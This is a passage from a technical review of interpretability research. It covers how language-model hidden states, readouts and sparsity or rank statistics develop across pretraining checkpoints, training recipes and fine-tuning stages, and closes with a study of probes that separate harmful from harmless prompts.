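To find out what hidden states represent at different stages, researchers need to recognise the same feature in several checkpoints. Separately trained sparse autoencoders are not stable enough for this. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. In one case, on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features matched. If a feature seems to disappear between two checkpoints, its disappearance could therefore be an artefact of training a new autoencoder.

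Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, avoided this by training one dictionary on several checkpoints together, a method called a crosscoder. With $x_c$ for the hidden state that checkpoint $c$ produces for a token, the crosscoder computes one shared list of feature activations and uses it to reconstruct every checkpoint's hidden state:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c W_{\text{enc}}^c x_c + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{x}_c = W_{\text{dec}}^c f + b_{\text{dec}}^c.$$

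Each checkpoint has its own matrices, so a feature can have a large effect on the reconstruction for one checkpoint and none for another. A penalty keeps most activations at zero.

Bayazit and colleagues applied this to the middle layer of Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and the multilingual model BLOOM-1B, and looked for features that help a model match verbs to their subjects. For each feature and checkpoint, they estimated the indirect effect (IE), which is how much removing the feature would shift the model towards the wrong verb. They then calculated each checkpoint's share of the total:

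$$\text{RelIE}_c = \frac{|\text{IE}_c|}{\sum_{c'} |\text{IE}_{c'}|}.$$

In Pythia-1B, accuracy on the agreement tests rose from about chance to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens. The features that mattered most also changed. The table gives the RelIE of some of them at three checkpoints.

| What activates the feature | 1B tokens | 4B tokens | 286B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fragment "ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
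| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Early features often detect particular words or fragments, while many later ones respond to grammatical classes. New features kept appearing after accuracy levelled off at about 4 billion tokens, so the model was still changing how it solved the task. In BLOOM, several features that were initially specific to one language were replaced by features shared across languages, particularly languages written in the Latin alphabet.

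The shift is a general tendency with exceptions, such as the "woman" feature. RelIE measures only relative importance, so effects of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.07 produce the same shares as effects of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. The feature descriptions rely on human judgement, and Bayazit and colleagues found early features harder to interpret, which could exaggerate the contrast with later ones.

Their study concerns grammar and does not count how often the model had seen each word. A crosscoder would also be awkward for studying familiarity, because it gives each input a single set of activations for all checkpoints. If a direction marks unknown names and the model learns a name between two checkpoints, the direction should be active for that name only at the earlier one. A single crosscoder feature cannot represent that change, so the crosscoder would have to divide the direction into several features, according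 to when the model learned each name. Training a separate linear probe at each checkpoint would be simpler.

### Signals for known and unknown names

Finished models have features that distinguish known from unknown entities. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find them in two Gemma 2 models. The features that made this distinction best across entity types were in the middle layers. Like the Bielik study of famous and obscure names, this work does not show when in pretraining the distinction arose.

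Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026), in *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, came closer to a test based on training data. They trained linear probes on the hidden state at a name's last token to distinguish real names from invented ones with a similar background. They tested Pythia models, whose training corpus is public, and counted how often samples of both kinds of name appeared in it. Depending on the relation, the median real name appeared 112 to 1,989 times, and the median invented name at most twice. The probes achieved an AUROC above 0.9 in models with more than 2 billion weights, and worked best just before the middle layer.

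Invented names may still look different from real ones because a language model generated them. Running the same probe on Pythia's step-0 checkpoint would show how much of the signal comes from spelling alone, and running it on later checkpoints would show when the rest appears. No one seems to have published such a study, for either linear probes or autoencoder features.

A controlled experiment suggests that exposure can be hard to infer from a hidden state even when the model has learned the facts. In *Predicting Training Exposure and Response Reliability in a Small Language Model*, Suslov (2026) fine-tuned a model with 0.6 billion weights on synthetic biographies of invented people until it answered all 384 sampled training questions correctly. A classifier then used the hidden state at the end of each question to predict whether the fine-tuning data had included the requested information,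 omitted it, or included only part of it. The classifier was right 67% to 69% of the time overall, but only about half the time on questions where part of the information had been included. Because the exposure came from fine-tuning, the result does not show what pretraining alone produces.

Unfamiliar subjects may also have shorter hidden states. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) studied wrong answers that hardly depended on the subject of the question. In the middle layers of Llama 3 8B, the hidden states at the subject's tokens were about 5% shorter for these answers than for correct ones. Such answers made up 94% of responses about the least popular subjects, as measured by page views, and 34% of responses about the most popular. The difference in length alone would lower the mean absolute value, one of the density measures, by about 5%,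 which Jin and colleagues would interpret as a sign of sparsity. Comparisons of familiar and unfamiliar names should therefore use one of the scale-free measures.

### Exposure counts and density

The closest precedent for the missing test suggests the opposite of the claim. *Sparsity Emerges Naturally in Neural Language Models* (Saphra and Lopez, 2019) related word counts to the sparsity of activations throughout training, but in an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time. It measured sparsity as $\|v\|_2/\|v\|_1$, which ranks vectors with the same number of dimensions in the same order as Hoyer sparsity. More frequent input words had sparser activations, most clearly in the word embeddings and the lower of the network's two layers.

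The evidence is less clear for the words the model was predicting. The abstract associates frequent target words with more dispersed activations, but the main text reports no correlation between target-word frequency and sparsity in the top layer, which is the closest counterpart to a transformer's last hidden state.

This result is weak evidence about unfamiliar inputs in modern models. Saphra and Lopez removed sentences containing words that occurred fewer than 100 times, and replaced the rare words that remained with a single placeholder. Their correlations also use raw counts, so a few very common words, mostly grammatical ones such as "the", strongly influence the results. A difference between "the" and an ordinary noun may reflect grammar more than familiarity.

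*Sparse or Dense?* (2026) reports that computation is denser when the predicted word is rarer, as Kervadec and colleagues also found. Neither study counts how often the input appeared in pretraining, so they do not fill the gap either.

LMEnt has what the missing test requires. A researcher could put many names into the same short sentence, so that every prompt ends on the same token, and measure the Top-k energy $S_t(e)$ of the last hidden state at each checkpoint. A natural model to fit is

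$$S_t(e) = a_e + b_t + \beta \ln\big(1 + N_t(e)\big) + \varepsilon_{e,t}.$$

The term $a_e$ accounts for fixed features of a name, such as odd spelling. The term $b_t$ accounts for changes that affect all names during training, and $\varepsilon_{e,t}$ is the remaining variation. If greater exposure makes hidden states denser, $\beta$ should be negative.

The test would fail, however, if every entity appeared at a steady rate. With $N_t(e) = r_e t$ and large counts, $\ln N_t(e) = \ln r_e + \ln t$. The first term depends only on the entity and the second only on $t$, so $a_e$ and $b_t$ would absorb all of the effect of exposure. Entities with few or uneven mentions avoid this problem. For example, two villages might each appear ten times in one pass through the data, with all the mentions of one in the first half and all the mentions of the other in the second. Halfway through, the model has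 been trained on ten mentions of one village and none of the other.

If the training text is in effectively random order, which village comes first is a matter of chance, so a consistent difference in density at the halfway checkpoint would be strong evidence that exposure affects density. Ten mentions may have only a small effect, but LMEnt covers more than 7 million entities, so it could be detectable by averaging over many such pairs.

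## Whether the training recipe sets the timing

A single training run can show when a statistic changes, but not why it changes then. In Pythia, the readout reorganises between steps 512 and 1,600, and the learning rate peaks at step 1,430. The model might need a billion tokens of text before its readout can form, or the readout might simply change most when the learning rate is high. Comparing Pythia models of different sizes can't separate these explanations, because the models share a batch size and a warmup schedule. Researchers have to train again with one setting changed and check whether the readout reorganises at a different time.

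Such experiments are rare because each one requires a whole training run, and none seems to have tracked Top-k energy. The most informative one concerns the readout.

### How the readout develops

He et al. tracked the readout with a crosscoder like that of Bayazit et al., but fitted it to the readout's rows at 32 checkpoints instead of to hidden states. They measured a feature's strength at each checkpoint by how far it moves the logits of its tokens for a given hidden state, which shows the training step at which each feature peaks.

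One study combined six measures of change between neighbouring checkpoints to find when the readout changed most. The combined score is high only when several measures are high together. The study then shifted each measure randomly in time to estimate how often this would happen by chance. In Pythia models with 160 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion weights, the score peaked between steps 512 and 1,600, which is 0.4% to 1.1% of the way through training. The p-values were 0.005, 0.005 and 0.04, respectively. Simpler measures of how far the readout moves, which need no dictionary, peak slightly earlier, in the checkpoint interval ending at step 256 or 512.

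The readout also becomes organised by meaning around this time. He and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise 35 broad word categories, such as nouns for animals, from the readout rows of Pythia-160M. Median accuracy rose from 50% at the start of training to 87% at the end, and all 35 categories were recognisable by step 1,000.

In OLMo 2 7B, the score peaked 1% to 3% of the way through the main training stage, though this peak could be due to chance (p = 0.12). The percentages look similar to Pythia's, but OLMo 2 trained on far more text, about 4 trillion tokens. Its peak therefore came at 40 to 120 billion tokens, compared with 1 to 3.4 billion in Pythia. If the two peaks reflect the same event, that event doesn't occur at a fixed number of tokens.

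### Encoded before expressed

A hidden state encodes information if a linear probe can decode that information from it, and the model expresses the information if its readout ranks the right answer above the wrong one. He et al. measured both on the same prompts. The table gives accuracy at choosing between two answers, where chance is 50%.

| Model and example prompt | Probe, step 0 | Probe, step 512 | Own readout, step 512 | Own readout, step 2,000 |
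|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B, "The keys to the cabinet" (are/is) | 60% | 93% | 50% | 100% |
| Pythia-1B, same task | 45% | 97% | 50% | 100% |
| Pythia-1B, "The author that admires the senators" (likes/like) | 56% | 100% | 22% | 55% |
| Pythia-6.9B, "Katherine can't help" (herself/himself) | 60% | 63% | 48% | 90% |

At step 512, the hidden states of Pythia-6.9B already encode whether the subject is singular or plural, while the model's answers are still at chance. Dating this ability from the outputs would therefore put it too late. The delay may be short, since the outputs had improved by the next checkpoint in this comparison, at step 1,000. In the last row, the probe and the outputs improve together, so not every case shows a delay. The gaps are longer for comparing numbers, but a probe on the untrained model already scores 86% or more on that task, probably because the probe learns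 which number tokens tend to be larger.

The *readout swap* that turned "is" into "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" can test whether the readout is responsible for such a gap. With the hidden state from step $t$ and the readout from step $s$, the margin in favour of "are" is

$$m^{(t,s)} = h^{(t)} \cdot \big(w_{\text{are}}^{(s)} - w_{\text{is}}^{(s)}\big).$$

Suppose the hidden state is (1, 2), and subtracting the readout row for "is" from the row for "are" gives (0.5, −0.4). The margin is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, so "is" scores higher. If the difference in the final readout is (0.2, 0.6), the same hidden state gives a margin of 0.2 + 1.2 = 1.4, so "are" scores higher. The answer changes only because the readout changed.

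Across 320 prompts of this kind, Pythia-1B's readout at step 1,000 gave the right verb 80% of the time. Applying the final readout to the same hidden states raised accuracy to 92.5%. The improvement depends on the directions of the final readout's rows. When He and colleagues rotated the final readout as a whole to match the early one as closely as possible, accuracy fell to 57%, even though rotation preserves all the relations among the rows.

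At step 512, swapping in other readouts hardly helps with subject number. The best of the other intermediate readouts scored 49% in Pythia-6.9B, so the hidden states seem to encode number in a direction that none of these readouts uses to choose a verb. The hidden states probably also had to change for the answers to improve, so a lagging readout doesn't fully explain this gap.

The lag in general next-token prediction is also smaller for English than for all the test languages combined. On Wikipedia text in nine languages, the step-1,000 readout lowered the loss of Pythia-1B's step-256 hidden states by 1.50 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of loss). English made up only 2.3% of the test tokens but about 97% of Pythia's training text. For English, the best readout swap lowered the loss by only 0.05 nats, and the step-1,000 readout raised it.

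The agreement task also shows why density might miss an important change. When He and colleagues removed eight directions from Pythia-1B's hidden states at step 1,000, the states lost at most 1% of their length, but accuracy under the model's own readout fell from 78% to 50%. A change that small would barely affect Top-k energy. A study of familiarity should therefore record density, a probe's accuracy and the model's answers at each checkpoint, because they can change at different times.

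### A faster readout

To test whether the readout's learning rate affects its timing, He and colleagues trained four models with 31 million weights on the first 10 billion tokens of Pythia's data. All four started from the same weights and used the same data order. Three differed only in the readout's learning rate, and the fourth had half the usual warmup.

| Run | Median step at which features peak | Checkpoint with the most change in feature strength | Final validation loss (nats) |
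|---|---|---|---|
| Readout learning rate × 0.25 | 128 | 2,048 | 3.405 |
| Baseline | 64 | 1,024 | 3.381 |
| Readout learning rate × 4 | 32 | 512 | 3.369 |
| Baseline with half the warmup | 64 | 1,024 | 3.350 |

Each fourfold increase in the readout's learning rate halved the median peak step. At step 128, the fastest readout had a validation loss 1.20 nats below the baseline, so it gave the correct token about 3.3 times the probability on average. By the end of training, all four losses were within 0.06 nats of each other. A recipe could therefore look better early in training only because its readout learns faster.

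The early gap between encoding and expression was also larger when the readout was slower. He and colleagues measured this gap by comparing a probe's predictions of how common the next token is with the model's own predictions. The gap had closed by step 1,024 in every run except the one with the slowest readout, where it closed by step 2,048.

Halving the warmup did not move the median peak, but this is weaker evidence against an effect of warmup than it seems. During a warmup of $W$ steps to a maximum rate $\eta$, a readout with multiplier $m$ has a learning rate of $m\eta t/W$ at step $t$. Added up over all steps so far, this comes to about

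$$\frac{m\,\eta\,t^2}{2W}.$$

If features peak when this total reaches a fixed value, the peak step is proportional to $\sqrt{W/m}$. This rule matches the observed peaks at steps 128, 64 and 32. It also predicts that halving the warmup moves the peak from step 64 to about step 45. The runs have no checkpoints between steps 32 and 64, so a shift of that size could easily have gone unnoticed. The rule is only a guess that fits three points, but it would be easy to test with more closely spaced checkpoints.

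Relative to the baseline, the shorter warmup lowered the validation loss at step 1,024 by 0.52 nats and reduced the share of features that stayed strong throughout training from 40% to 1%. He and colleagues treat these shares with caution because the percentages depend on the thresholds used to classify features.

The experiment covers only one small model size, with one run per condition, and fitting three crosscoders to each run does not replace repeated training. The readout holds about 42% of the weights in these models, compared with 10% in Pythia-1B, so its learning rate may matter less in larger models. The "final" losses were measured while the learning rate was still within 0.2% of its maximum, and a full run would have lowered the learning rate substantially.

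The speed of the readout can also affect measurements of density. The fastest readout ended with rows about twice as long as those of the slowest, and the gains of the final normalisation shrank to compensate. The smaller gains alone would probably lower the mean absolute value of the normalised hidden state in the fast run. Top-k energy would not change if all the gains shrank by the same factor.

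### Steps, tokens and batch size

A larger batch size can make an event occur after fewer training steps but more tokens. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) shows this for induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If "A B" appeared earlier in the text and the current token is "A", they raise the probability of "B".

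They trained small models with different batch sizes $B$ and context lengths $C$, and found that the number of steps before induction heads begin to form is approximately

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}.$$

Doubling the batch size reduces the number of steps by 23%, but each step uses twice as much text, so the number of tokens rises by 55%. With Pythia's settings, the formula gives about step 390, or 0.8 billion tokens. Model size had no significant effect, and the timing was similar across three random seeds in the six configurations tested.

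Training on text with more repeated word pairs produced stronger induction heads but did not clearly change when they appeared. Induction heads did not form with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer. With a context of 1,024 tokens, a batch size of 64 gave the lowest final loss, although larger batches produced induction heads after fewer steps.

The formula for induction heads shows that neither steps nor tokens are a neutral unit for comparing the timing of two runs. The fraction of training completed is not neutral either, because it depends on when the developers planned to stop. Induction heads are not a hidden-state statistic, so the formula may not apply to density or spread.

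### What repeats across seeds

In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained five sizes of Pythia, from 14 to 410 million weights, with ten seeds each. They used probes to measure how well hidden states encode seven kinds of information, including parts of speech, sentiment and topic. In nearly every run, the scores began to improve around step 1,000 and had mostly levelled off by step 10,000. The curves for different model sizes had almost the same shape, with an average correlation of 0.99.

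Two of the ten 410M runs were exceptions, with loss spikes and sudden drops in accuracy. Statistics of their weights had begun to diverge from those of the other runs long before. Someone who studied only one of these two runs could have mistaken its instability for a general phase of training.

The seeds changed both the initial weights and the data order, so the results can't separate their effects. Every run used the same warmup, batch size and learning-rate schedule. The agreement between runs shows that the timing isn't due to chance, but the recipe could still determine it. Van der Wal and colleagues found one sign that it might. The directions used by the probes shifted most between checkpoints at around step 2,000, soon after warmup, and the shifts then shrank roughly in line with the learning rate.

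Predictions vary more across seeds than probe scores do. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token probabilities of models trained from five seeds at each size. The models became more alike between steps 16 and 256, as they learned how common each token is. They then diverged until about step 2,000, while they were learning to use context, and slowly became more alike again, though the smallest models never fully did. Fehlauer and colleagues caution that warmup may have influenced the early phases. The readout reorganises while the models diverge, so some of the disagreement could come from the readouts rather than from what the hidden states encode.

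The models were less alike on infrequent tokens at the end of training than before it began. A study of familiarity compares rare cases like these with common ones, so it needs several seeds even if the average over all inputs looks stable.

Other architectures seem to learn in a similar order. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* found that transformers and two recurrent designs, Mamba and RWKV, all come to match the statistics of longer and longer word sequences. This result is also based on the models' outputs, so it does not show that their hidden states develop alike. No published study appears to report Top-k energy across the PolyPythias seeds, although the checkpoints are public.

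### Optimisers and density

The optimiser can change how dense a model's vectors are even when the data stay the same. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, trained GPT-2 models for 4,000 steps with AdamW and with Muon, a newer optimiser that gives all directions of a weight matrix's update roughly equal strength. They measured the vectors entering and leaving each linear layer with

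$$\frac{\|x\|_1}{\sqrt{d}\,\|x\|_2},$$

which is almost exactly one minus the Hoyer sparsity when there are thousands of coordinates. The vectors were sparser with AdamW, especially those entering the layers.

Liu and colleagues explain this by the fact that Adam-like optimisers limit how much each weight can change. If no weight moves by more than $r$, no output can change by more than $r\|x\|_1$, where $x$ is the input. Among inputs of equal Euclidean length, this limit is lower for sparse ones. For example, $\|x\|_1$ is 1 for (1, 0, 0, 0) and 2 for (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). They argue that such optimisers therefore act like a penalty on $\|x\|_1$, which favours sparse vectors. Two other optimisers they built on the same principle produced the sparsity pattern it predicts.

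Both models trained on the same text, so familiarity can't explain the difference. The optimiser might make all vectors sparser without affecting the gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, so the result does not refute Jin and colleagues. But it means density levels can't be compared between models trained with different optimisers. The measurements are averages over layers and include feed-forward neurons, so they may not apply to the last hidden state.

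Adam produces sparsity partly through the outlier coordinates seen in trained models. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) introduced a version of Adam that works in a different set of axes, which almost eliminated the outliers.

Spread also depends on the optimiser, particularly for less frequent tokens. Jha and Reagen (*Same Architecture, Different Capacity*, 2026) widened the feed-forward networks of small models and measured the participation ratio of their activations. For the rarest group of tokens, this ratio grew as width to the power 0.44 with AdamW and 1.02 with Muon. In a network eight times as wide, activations would spread over about 2.5 times as many directions with AdamW and 8.3 times as many with Muon. The AdamW figure is approximate because the power law fits those results less well.

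Differences in spread remained even when models had similar losses. Jha and Reagen trained AdamW models for longer until their losses matched those of models trained with some variants of Dion, an optimiser related to Muon, but the activations still had different spectra. The weights differed too. *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026) reports that the singular values of a 124M model's attention matrices were more even with Muon than with AdamW at every checkpoint.

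### Weight decay and the end of the schedule

The last hidden states of finished models are less sensitive to the training recipe than the readout is. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 small models, varying batch size, learning rate, weight decay and other settings. The readout's effective rank was higher with larger batches and stronger weight decay. The effective rank of the last hidden states across inputs varied much less and had little correlation with the readout's. Neither rank reliably predicted performance.

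Kulkarni and colleagues also found a higher readout rank in models trained on more tokens, but those models used larger batches for the same number of steps, so batch size alone could explain the increase.

Weight decay raised the rank of the readout in these models, but *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found that it lowers the rank of attention matrices. A statistic of one set of weights is therefore a poor substitute for measuring hidden states.

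The late compression that Li and colleagues observed in Pythia could also depend on the recipe, because the learning rate was falling at the same time. The 108 models provide little evidence on this, since Kulkarni and colleagues compared only schedules that lowered the learning rate by at least 90%. A direct test would branch a run at the peak of RankMe, then hold the learning rate constant in one copy and lower it in the other. If RankMe fell only in the second copy, compression would depend on the schedule rather than on longer training alone.

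## What fine-tuning changes and what was there before it

Most of the evidence that harder prompts give sparser hidden states comes from models that were probably already fine-tuned. Jin and colleagues also found a small gap in sparsity without any fine-tuning. In the largest of the transformers that they pretrained on invented facts, Top-5% energy was about half a percentage point higher for hard, unseen facts than for memorised ones. So fine-tuning isn't necessary for a gap in that setting, but we can't infer from this result how much of the gap in Qwen and Llama existed before their developers fine-tuned them.

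Answering that requires the same prompts, layer, token position and statistic at every stage of one model line. With $D$ for the average sparsity of unfamiliar inputs minus that of familiar ones, the gap in the final model is the sum of what each stage contributed:

$$D_{\text{final}} = D_0 + (D_{\text{base}} - D_0) + (D_{\text{SFT}} - D_{\text{base}}) + (D_{\text{DPO}} - D_{\text{SFT}}) + (D_{\text{final}} - D_{\text{DPO}}).$$

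Suppose the gap is 0.1 points in the untrained model, 0.8 in the base model, 1.3 after supervised fine-tuning and 1.2 after both later stages. Pretraining then added 0.7 points and fine-tuning added a net 0.4.

No published study appears to have made this comparison for density. Researchers have made partial comparisons for spread, local dimension, linear directions and tolerance to zeroed activations.

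### Spread through three stages of fine-tuning

Li and colleagues measured RankMe at intermediate checkpoints of Llama 3.1 8B as it went through Tülu 3.1, an open fine-tuning recipe from Ai2. RankMe rose steadily during supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference training (DPO), then fell steadily during reinforcement learning (RLVR). The effect of fine-tuning on spread therefore depends on the stage, and comparing only the base and final models could miss most of the change because the rise and fall partly cancel.

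For the rise under DPO, Li and colleagues offer an explanation based on the loss. DPO gives each answer a score $r$, which is higher the more probable the answer has become relative to the model before DPO. With $r_w$ for the better answer and $r_l$ for the worse one, the loss is

$$-\log \frac{e^{r_w}}{e^{r_w} + e^{r_l}}.$$

This has the same form as the contrastive losses used to train some image models, which learn to pick out a matching image from non-matching ones. Earlier work found that these models' representations spread out during training. The analogy is reasonable, but Li and colleagues did not test it by changing the loss. Each stage also uses different data and starts from the previous stage's result, so the objective may not be the only cause of the rises and the fall.

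They then tested whether the fall in RankMe went along with less varied answers. On AMC-23, a set of competition mathematics problems, they generated 512 answers per problem and calculated pass@$k$, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is correct. If $c$ of the $N$ generated answers to a problem are correct, the estimate for that problem is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{N-c}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}.$$

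After 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model did better than its DPO parent at pass@16 but worse than both that parent and an intermediate checkpoint at pass@256.

The order of the two models can reverse as the number of samples grows. Suppose the parent gets 10 of 512 answers right on each of two problems. Its average is 27% at pass@16 and 99.9% at pass@256. Suppose reinforcement learning then raises the number of right answers to 256 on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second. The tuned model's average is 50% at both sample counts, which is higher than the parent's at pass@16 and lower at pass@256.

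Reinforcement learning could lower both RankMe and the variety of answers without one change causing the other, although Li and colleagues suggest that a higher effective rank helps a model search for solutions. RankMe describes how hidden states vary between texts, while pass@256 depends on how varied the answers to one problem are. For example, doubling every normalised last hidden state doubles every logit but leaves RankMe unchanged, because the proportions of variance stay the same. If two tokens have logits of 1 and 0, the doubling changes their probabilities from 73% and 27% to 88% and 12%, so the answers become less varied.

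Li and colleagues followed pretraining in OLMo 2 and Pythia, but they followed the stages of fine-tuning in Llama, which has no public pretraining checkpoints. They did not follow any single model from random weights to reinforcement learning.

### The same fine-tuning after more pretraining

In another experiment, Li and colleagues fine-tuned successive pretraining checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B in the same way, using five random seeds. They trained on Anthropic-HH, a collection of about 161,000 conversations, with the preferred replies as targets.

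Models with more pretraining had a lower loss on held-out Anthropic-HH conversations. On AlpacaFarm, a different set of instructions and answers, longer pretraining did not help. (Li and colleagues describe the loss there as increasing in their text and as levelling off in a figure caption, so the size of any harm is unclear.)

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned the same checkpoints on AlpacaFarm and had a language model judge whether the AlpacaFarm or Anthropic-HH version answered a set of test instructions better. With more pretraining, the Anthropic-HH version's win rate fell from 14% to 9%, while RankMe in the base model rose. They conclude that heavily pretrained models are more sensitive to a mismatch between fine-tuning and test data.

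The win rate is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because it depends on both models. It would also fall if longer pretraining improved the AlpacaFarm version more, even if the Anthropic-HH version got no worse. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of RankMe, since longer pretraining changes the whole model. It does show that the result of fine-tuning depends on the starting checkpoint, so researchers can't assume that fine-tuning has the same effect on every base model.

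An older study had found that pretraining makes fine-tuning easier in one respect. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Gupta and Zettlemoyer, 2020) restricted fine-tuning to a small number of directions in the space of weights. In the simplest version of this method, the tuned weights are

$$\theta = \theta_0 + Pz,$$

where $\theta_0$ holds the pretrained weights, $P$ is a fixed random matrix, and training adjusts only the $d$ numbers in $z$. The "intrinsic dimension" of a task is the smallest $d$ that reaches 90% of the performance of ordinary fine-tuning. Across checkpoints of RoBERTa-Base, which learns to fill in missing words, this number fell steadily as pretraining continued.

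This intrinsic dimension is different from that of the hidden states, because changing a single number in $z$ can change many weights at once and move the hidden states of different inputs in different directions. The result suggests that pretraining prepares a model for later tasks, but it doesn't show how fine-tuning changes the hidden states.

### Local dimension falls on the fine-tuning text

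Ruppik and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, measured hidden states on the same texts before and after fine-tuning. They trained RoBERTa-Base for five passes over 10,000 examples from MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations about tasks such as booking a hotel. They estimated the local dimension around tokens in the last layer, using 128 neighbours for each.

| Text | Seen in pretraining? | Seen in fine-tuning? | Standardised difference |
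|---|---|---|---|
| MultiWOZ dialogues | No | Same source, different examples | 1.19 |
| Wikipedia | Yes | No | 0.10 |
| Reddit comments | No | No | 0.08 |

The standardised difference is the gap between the average dimensions before and after fine-tuning, divided by the typical variation between tokens. If the estimates follow a bell curve, a value of 1.19 means that a random token from the tuned model has a lower dimension than a random token from the base model about 80% of the time. A value of 0.10 means this happens 53% of the time, barely more often than chance.

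This looks like an effect of familiarity, since the dimension fell on the kind of text the model had just trained on and hardly changed elsewhere. But it fell about as much on the validation and test dialogues as on the training dialogues. Domenichelli and colleagues found a similar result in Pythia, where local dimension was almost the same for training and test excerpts from the Pile. Local dimension seems to reflect how well a model has adapted to a type of text more than whether it has seen a given passage.

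Further fine-tuning can reverse the fall in dimension. When Ruppik and colleagues trained a BERT model to recognise emotions in dialogue, the average dimension dropped from 9.94 to about 7.25 in the first pass through the data, then climbed to about 8 over the rest of training. The validation loss also rose after the first pass, a sign of overfitting, but the model kept improving on rare emotions for a while. In a third task, tracking what a user wants in a conversation, the dimension kept falling after the validation loss had reached its minimum. It levelled off only when accuracy did, after about 25,000 batches.

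This need not contradict the rise in RankMe during supervised fine-tuning, because hidden states can spread over more directions overall while varying in fewer directions locally. The two studies also used different models, objectives and statistics, and Ruppik and colleagues advise against comparing absolute dimensions between architectures. Neither result shows whether fine-tuning makes individual hidden states denser, because rotating them all together can change their density but leaves both statistics unchanged.

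### Starting from language or from random weights

Another way to find out what pretraining contributes is to give the same later training to a pretrained language model and a copy that starts from random weights. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* did this with Qwen3-0.6B, which has 1,024 coordinates per hidden state. The researchers trained both models to predict the next value in series of measurements. They divided the range of values into 1,024 bins and treated each bin as a token, so the models could use ordinary next-token prediction.

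They then calculated effective rank across many tokens, using RankMe's entropy formula, and averaged it over the layers. They left out the first position so that the attention sink would not dominate the result.

| Starting weights | Input | Effective rank at the start | Effective rank later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Time series | About 440 | About 10 |
| Language model | Time series | About 50 | About 27 |
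| Language model | English text | About 165 | About 25 |

The randomly initialised model lost most of its spread within 500 steps. The pretrained model started with much less spread but ended with almost three times the rank, even though both had trained on the same series. The final value of a statistic can therefore depend on earlier training as well as on the latest data.

Pretraining also made learning faster. With all weights trainable, the randomly initialised model needed about 6.8 times as many steps as the pretrained one to reach the same forecasting error. Even so, the two models came to represent simple waves in similar ways. Their CKA scores in the middle layer were between 0.855 and 0.988. CKA measures how closely the similarities between inputs in one model match those in the other, and it is 1 if the hidden states differ only by a rotation and a change of scale. The variance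 was less concentrated in the pretrained model, however. Across the three layers shown, two directions accounted for 72–73% of the variance for a sine wave in the randomly initialised model, but only 25–41% in the pretrained one.

As the rank on English text fell from 165 to 25, text prediction became much worse. The researchers interpret this as catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites old abilities. Part of the cause may be that they assigned the 1,024 bins to the first 1,024 vocabulary entries, which in a tokenizer like Qwen's are mostly single characters and very common word fragments. Training on time series would then directly overwrite the starting vectors of tokens that appear in nearly all English text. In Ruppik and colleagues' experiment, where the new data was still English, measurements on text from other sources hardly changed.

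The comparison also doesn't cleanly separate pretraining from fine-tuning. Alibaba uses the name Qwen3-0.6B for its tuned chat model and Qwen3-0.6B-Base for the version with pretraining only. If the researchers used the model they name, their "language-pretrained" starting point already included instruction tuning. Repeating the experiment from the base version would show whether that tuning affected the results. All the results come from one small model and one way of turning numbers into tokens.

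### A probe that works before training

A high score from a linear probe may not show that a base model already represents something before fine-tuning. Maruyama and Pace give an example in a LessWrong post. They studied how Olmo 3 7B distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, using 39 checkpoints from random weights through pretraining, SFT and DPO to the final Instruct model.

At each checkpoint, researchers averaged the layer 15 hidden states of harmful prompts and of harmless prompts separately, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. They then scored each held-out prompt by projecting its hidden state onto this direction. The scores separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly, even close to initialisation, when the model had learned nothing about harm.

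Random weights can do this because they still give every word its own vector. Suppose an untrained model's hidden state is roughly the sum of the vectors $e_w$ for the words in the prompt. If word $w$ appears $f_w$ times in an average harmful prompt and $g_w$ times in an average harmless one, the direction is

$$\sum_w (f_w - g_w)\, e_w.$$

Random vectors with thousands of coordinates are nearly perpendicular. If each word has a random vector of length 1, projecting a new prompt onto this direction therefore gives about the sum of $f_w - g_w$ over the words in the prompt. If "steal" appears an average of 0.2 times per harmful prompt and never in harmless ones, each "steal" adds about 0.2 to the score. The probe is counting telltale words, which only requires different words to have distinct vectors in the model.

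Maruyama and Pace tested this by having a language model rewrite the test prompts with different vocabulary. In some categories, the AUROC at early checkpoints dropped from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8, but for violence and privacy it stayed near the maximum. In a stricter test, they paired harmful prompts with harmless ones of the same structure. The probe scored near chance on the untrained model and better on later checkpoints, as expected if the model was learning the distinction. When they used harmless prompts with different phrasing and sentence structure, early scores were high again. The probe could evidently use differences in style as well as vocabulary.

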